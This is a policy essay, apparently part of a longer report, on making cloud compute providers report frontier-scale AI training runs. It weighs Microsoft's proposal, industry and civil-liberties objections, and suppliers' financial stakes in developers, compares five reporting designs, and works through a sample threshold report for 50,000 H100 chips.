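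Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026), a more detailed policy paper from the same month, would have providers find out who is obtaining frontier-scale compute, who ultimately controls that customer, and whether its later activity points to compromise, evasion or serious misuse. OpenAI could train a model five times larger than its last one, under its own name, without raising any of these concerns. The paper relies on compulsory government testing before release to discover what new models can do. It also calls for legislation that would let the government restrict a company's access to computing power. This is the enforcement role, but with officials rather than the provider making the decision.

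Microsoft would gain in several ways if every cloud company had to check its customers. No customer could avoid the questions by leaving Microsoft, and the cost would be a greater burden for smaller providers. The newsletter Interconnected pointed out in 2023 that the largest clouds already serve banks and know how to satisfy their auditors. It supported the idea but called the likely result "regulatory capture". Endicott (2026), in *Microsoft doesn't follow the AI safety rules it just pitched to Congress*, accused the company of "pulling up the ladder on smaller rivals". Smith presents customer checks as extra protection for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Those models bring cloud companies business from far more customers than the few big developers, so Microsoft would presumably rather have officials screen the users than restrict the models.

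None of this makes the proposal wrong. Microsoft's own models would also face the tests, and *Closing the Remote Access Loop*, an article in Issues in Science and Technology, also recommends that cloud companies verify their customers and report to federal authorities. But Microsoft's position has not been entirely consistent. It belongs to the software trade body BSA, and BSA (2024) told the Commerce Department that customers, not cloud companies, should have to report large training runs, though members do not necessarily endorse everything in a trade body's comments.

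### The objections

Most of the arguments against supplier reporting appear in the comments the Commerce Department received in April 2024 on its draft rule for foreign cloud customers.

Small providers complained most often about cost. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), most of whose members are small or medium-sized, cited a survey of banks that put the cost of one customer review at $500 to $4,500. Commerce had assumed $39. A provider with a million customers would pay at least $500 million by the survey's figures, compared with $39 million by Commerce's. The survey's figures are probably too high for cloud providers, since banks look more closely at their customers than the draft required, and the firm behind the survey sells software for such reviews. The cost would matter much less if the duty covered only customers who rent frontier-scale clusters. Renting 50,000 H100s for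 two months costs about $146 million at $2 per chip-hour, so a $4,500 review would add 0.003%. The survey also found that a review took between 31 and 210 days, and that delay would be a bigger problem than the cost for a start-up waiting for its machines.

Several groups argued that the checks would not work. The US-China Business Council (USCBC, 2024) called customer verification easy to circumvent. CCIA's *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2024) predicted that malicious customers would use stolen identities. It relied on a September 2023 report by a presidential advisory committee on telecommunications security, which had concluded that identity checks were unlikely to reduce abuse by foreign hackers. The Record wrote in 2023 that Amazon had co-led a report to the president criticising the policy, apparently the one CCIA relied on. The draft's identity checks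 were meant for hackers who rent a few servers briefly, and a stolen credit card would not be enough to rent 50,000 chips. The objection still applies to a small number of well-funded customers who are determined to hide, because they could rent that many through a shell company.

The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2024), a civil-liberties group, worried that to establish that a customer was American, a provider would in practice have to ask for a passport or green card and would probably keep a copy, which hackers could steal. It mentioned journalists and dissidents among the people at risk. A high threshold answers this objection, because such people do not rent frontier-scale clusters. It does not answer CDT's legal objection, which rests on the Stored Communications Act and which only Congress can remove. CDT also pointed out that officials could already demand records with a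 subpoena, court order or warrant, so its alternative resembles a duty to answer on request.

CDT and BSA criticised the draft's trigger for reporting, a model with "potential capabilities" useful in cyberattacks. CDT noted that models already on the market could help write attack software, so almost any large model would qualify. BSA suggested a fixed compute threshold, such as 10²⁶ FLOP, but acknowledged that it would miss powerful smaller models.

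Providers also said they did not have the information. CCIA (2024) and ten other trade associations wrote in a joint letter that cloud companies have no ready access to details of their customers' training or cybersecurity practices. That is correct, so suppliers should not have to report them. BSA went further, writing that providers lacked the technical ability to tell what a customer was using a large amount of compute for. The 2026 telemetry experiments make that claim hard to defend, although nobody has published a test on a frontier-size cluster.

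Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at the Georgia Institute of Technology, makes a more basic objection. He argues that AI is an outgrowth of ordinary computing and uses the same chips, networks, software and data, so governments cannot regulate AI computing without the rules spreading to all computing. The 2024 draft supports his prediction. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition thought its definitions might cover blog-hosting and cloud storage, and objected to making everybody "get a license to use the Internet". But a reporting rule can avoid defining AI by counting chips above a certain speed on a single fast network, since few activities other than AI need tens of thousands of them. At that scale, the overreach Mueller predicts would amount to a few unnecessary reports on scientific simulations. It becomes serious if officials lower the threshold, or if developers make most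 of their progress through post-training and inference, which look more like ordinary cloud work.

CDT, BSA and CCIA warned that customers would leave for foreign providers. Heim and colleagues accept this risk and think their scheme depends on other countries adopting similar rules. A small customer can change clouds quickly, but a company that needs 50,000 linked chips has few sellers to choose from, and American companies own most of the world's AI compute. The risk also depends on how the law is written. Carnegie Endowment (2026) described large cloud companies investing more than $21 billion in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, where Chinese customers had reserved much of the capacity for five to seven years. A reporting duty that applied only to data centres in the United States would miss those sites, while one that followed American companies or American chips would reach many of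 them.

The trade associations suggested limiting reports to customers from "countries of concern" to avoid upsetting allies. That would help trade but remove nearly all the early warning, because the leading developers are American. CCIA also warned that foreign governments might copy the rule. If the United States can make a provider report a European developer's run, other governments can demand the same about OpenAI's work on machines in their territory. Solving this would require an international agreement on a short common report. Microsoft proposes a common international baseline for customer checks that would include "protected information sharing".

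Developers have the most to lose from the reports, because a report on a training run could tell a rival when to expect the next model. Providers already know roughly what their customers are doing, as Anthropic has warned its investors. A reporting duty would add to that knowledge by making providers calculate the size of runs, which some contracts may now forbid. It would also put the information in government files, where foreign spies might steal it, and officials might remember it when they later took jobs in the industry. Keeping reports short, showing them to only a few people and deleting them once the question is settled would reduce the risk, but even the fact that a company passed a threshold in March would interest its competitors.

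### Suppliers that own or compete with their customers

Most large suppliers have a financial interest in the companies they would report on. The table gives stakes as the companies announced them, except Google's, which comes from court documents reported in 2025. Later funding rounds will have changed the percentages.

| Supplier | Frontier developers it supplies | Known stake in them | Its own competing models |
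|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | OpenAI, Anthropic | About 27% of OpenAI (October 2025); up to $5 billion pledged to Anthropic (November 2025) | Yes |
| Amazon | Anthropic, OpenAI | $8 billion invested in Anthropic by the end of 2024; up to $50 billion pledged to OpenAI (February 2026) | Yes |
| Google | Anthropic, Meta | About 14% of Anthropic (early 2025) | Yes, Gemini |
| SpaceX | Anthropic, Google | Owns SpaceXAI outright | Yes, Grok |
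| Nvidia | Nearly all, directly or through clouds | Up to $10 billion pledged to Anthropic (November 2025); $30 billion to OpenAI (February 2026) | Yes, mostly open-weight |
| CoreWeave | OpenAI, Meta | None known; OpenAI agreed to take $350 million of CoreWeave's shares (March 2025) | No |

A supplier that owns part of Anthropic has a reason to keep quiet, because it loses money if a report delays Anthropic's next model, while a competitor gains from the delay and has a reason to report too much. Google is both a part-owner and a competitor, and it also expects at least $121 billion in payments from Anthropic. It's impossible to say which motive would prevail, but only the fear of losing revenue has a precedent, in the opioid distributors that failed to report suspicious orders.

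A rule that requires a report at a fixed amount of compute leaves much less room for either motive than a rule based on suspicion. The opioid settlement's ban on sales staff taking part in reporting decisions would also be useful, and a provider that builds its own models should keep the reports from its model developers.

Heim and colleagues noted in 2024 that the US Federal Trade Commission and its British counterpart had already opened inquiries into ties between cloud companies and AI developers, but expected compute oversight to have a limited effect on competition because it would cover only jobs costing tens of millions of dollars or more.

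### Whether developers' own reports are enough

BSA's argument that customers should do the reporting is fairly strong. A developer knows the number format, the utilisation, the share of the cluster used in the final run and the results of its safety tests, while its provider can only estimate the first three. The reporting laws now in force in Europe and California put the duty on developers.

But those laws rely on developers to report honestly and completely. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reviewed the rules of the EU, the United States and Britain and found that none provided an independent technical way to check the compute figures developers report. Promises outside the law are even weaker. In September 2026 six leading AI companies agreed to voluntary safety standards that President Trump called "morally binding", according to BNN Bloomberg.

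A provider's figures would be a rough check on a developer's own report. For 50,000 H100s over two months, estimates range from 0.5 to 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, depending on utilisation and number format, so a developer that reported half of its true compute would probably escape notice. The best reasons for supplier reports are that they would expose a developer that left out a run altogether, and could reveal a company that had filed nothing because regulators had never heard of it.

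Supplier reports would not provide an independent check on Google DeepMind, because Google's cloud division is part of the same company. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition wanted providers to be able to rely on customers' own certifications about their AI models. This would have the same weakness, because providers would be repeating their customers' statements and the government would receive two reports based on one source.

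### Five designs

The table compares five possible duties for compute providers. These duties might provide evidence about whether a very large training run is under way, who is running it, and what the model will be able to do.

| Design | Claims it supports | False alarms | Cost to confidentiality | What the receiving agency must be able to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No duty, as now for American customers | None reliably; outsiders can estimate capacity from images and permits | Rumours only | None, apart from leaks | Read permits, company accounts and satellite images |
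| Answers on request | That a run is under way and who is running it, but only for customers the agency asks about | Few | High for the customer in question, almost none for others | Find its own leads, and have the legal power to ask |
| Aggregate statistics | That large-scale training is growing, but not who is responsible | Few; heavy use of finished models can look like training | Low, if no customer dominates the total | Combine several providers' figures and interpret a trend |
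| Threshold reports | That a run is under way and who is running it, as far as the provider's identity checks go | Few errors, but many reports that reveal nothing new | Moderate; a leak would reveal timing and rough size | Keep secrets, compare reports with developers' own, question customers |
| Suspicion reports | Mainly who is running it, when a customer hides its owner or purpose | Many; three in four flags were wrong in the earlier example of 1,000 jobs | High; providers must watch customers and describe their conduct | Investigate, work with prosecutors, tell providers which reports helped |

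No reporting design supports the claim about capability. For early warning, threshold reports combined with supplier answers to agency requests look like the best choice. A threshold report alerts the agency to a customer it would not have thought to ask about, and the agency can then ask other suppliers whether they also rent to that customer. Suspicion reports are better suited to export enforcement, where the suspicion would be of a breach of law.

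A draft House bill, *Know Your Customer Rules for U.S. Cloud Computing Companies* (2026), comes close to that last use. It would require providers to verify foreign customers and, if a customer has links to certain foreign entities, pass the results to the intelligence agencies and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. Those recipients make sense for finding Chinese companies behind shell firms. Reports on American developers would be better sent to a civilian office that can test models, because its staff would understand the reports and because foreign customers would be more alarmed by a provider that reports to intelligence agencies.

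Data vendors do not fit the threshold design because training data has no agreed unit that corresponds to FLOP. The subject of an order is more informative than its size, but developers also most want to protect it. A vendor could reasonably be required to answer specific questions from the agency, such as whether anyone has ordered training tasks on making pathogens more infectious, though the answers would show officials some of the industry's most valuable secrets.

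### A report on 50,000 chips

Suppose Congress has required threshold reports, with an exception to the Stored Communications Act and a safe harbour for the providers that file them. The rule fixes the calculation so that everybody gets the same answer: 8-bit rated speed, 35% utilisation and a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. A customer then runs 50,000 linked H100s for 61 days. The total under the rule is

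50,000 × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35 × 5.27 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

The job's estimated total passes 10²⁶ on day 34. If the customer is using 16-bit numbers, the true total will be about 9 × 10²⁵, below the threshold. The rule allows for this error because the provider cannot see the number format.

The provider has three days to file, compared with 15 days in the January 2024 draft, so the report arrives by day 37. The report has seven fields.

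| Field | Entry | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Legal name and company registration number | Contract |
| Beneficial owner | Name, marked "verified" or "stated by customer" | Identity check |
| Threshold | Passed under the rule's calculation; "possibly" in fact | Chip-hours |
| Comparison | No earlier large job with this provider | Billing records |
| Declared purpose | Training a language model | Customer's statement |
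| Agreement with readings | Power and network traffic consistent with training | Workload classifier |
| Contact | A compliance officer outside the sales team | Provider |

The provider withholds the number of chips, their type and location, the price and the exact start date. It does not send telemetry, and it does not need to look at the customer's code, data or model weights. If the agency later needs the chip count, it must ask in writing and give a reason.

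The report goes to the civilian testing office. An official first looks for the customer on a list of known frontier developers and in developers' own reports. If the customer were OpenAI, the official would only check that OpenAI had declared a run of about the right size. This customer is a two-year-old company that appears in neither place.

The office then sends the names of the company and its owner to the other large providers. One replies that another company with the same owner has been renting 20,000 H100s during the same weeks. Together, the two clusters could reach about 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP if they ran for the full period, but they may be working on different things. The official calls the customer, which explains that the second cluster is for experiments, says it plans to release its model in the autumn, and names the investment fund that paid for everything. The fund confirms this.

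The official now has an explanation but doesn't know how good the model will be, so the office asks to test it before release. Unless Congress has also passed something like Microsoft's testing law, the company may refuse. If it agrees, and releases the model about five months after training ends, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.5, the office has nearly six months from the day the report arrived to arrange the tests and prepare anyone who needs to know the results. The office adds the company to the list of known developers, so that later reports will matter only if they show a jump or disagree with the company's own. It also tells the provider that its report was useful.

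If the fund had never heard of the company, or if the owner turned out to be a nominee for a business on the Entity List, the testing office would instead pass the file to export investigators, who can issue subpoenas. The provider would keep its records for them. If the job had turned out to be a climate simulation, the official would have closed the file and deleted the customer's name.
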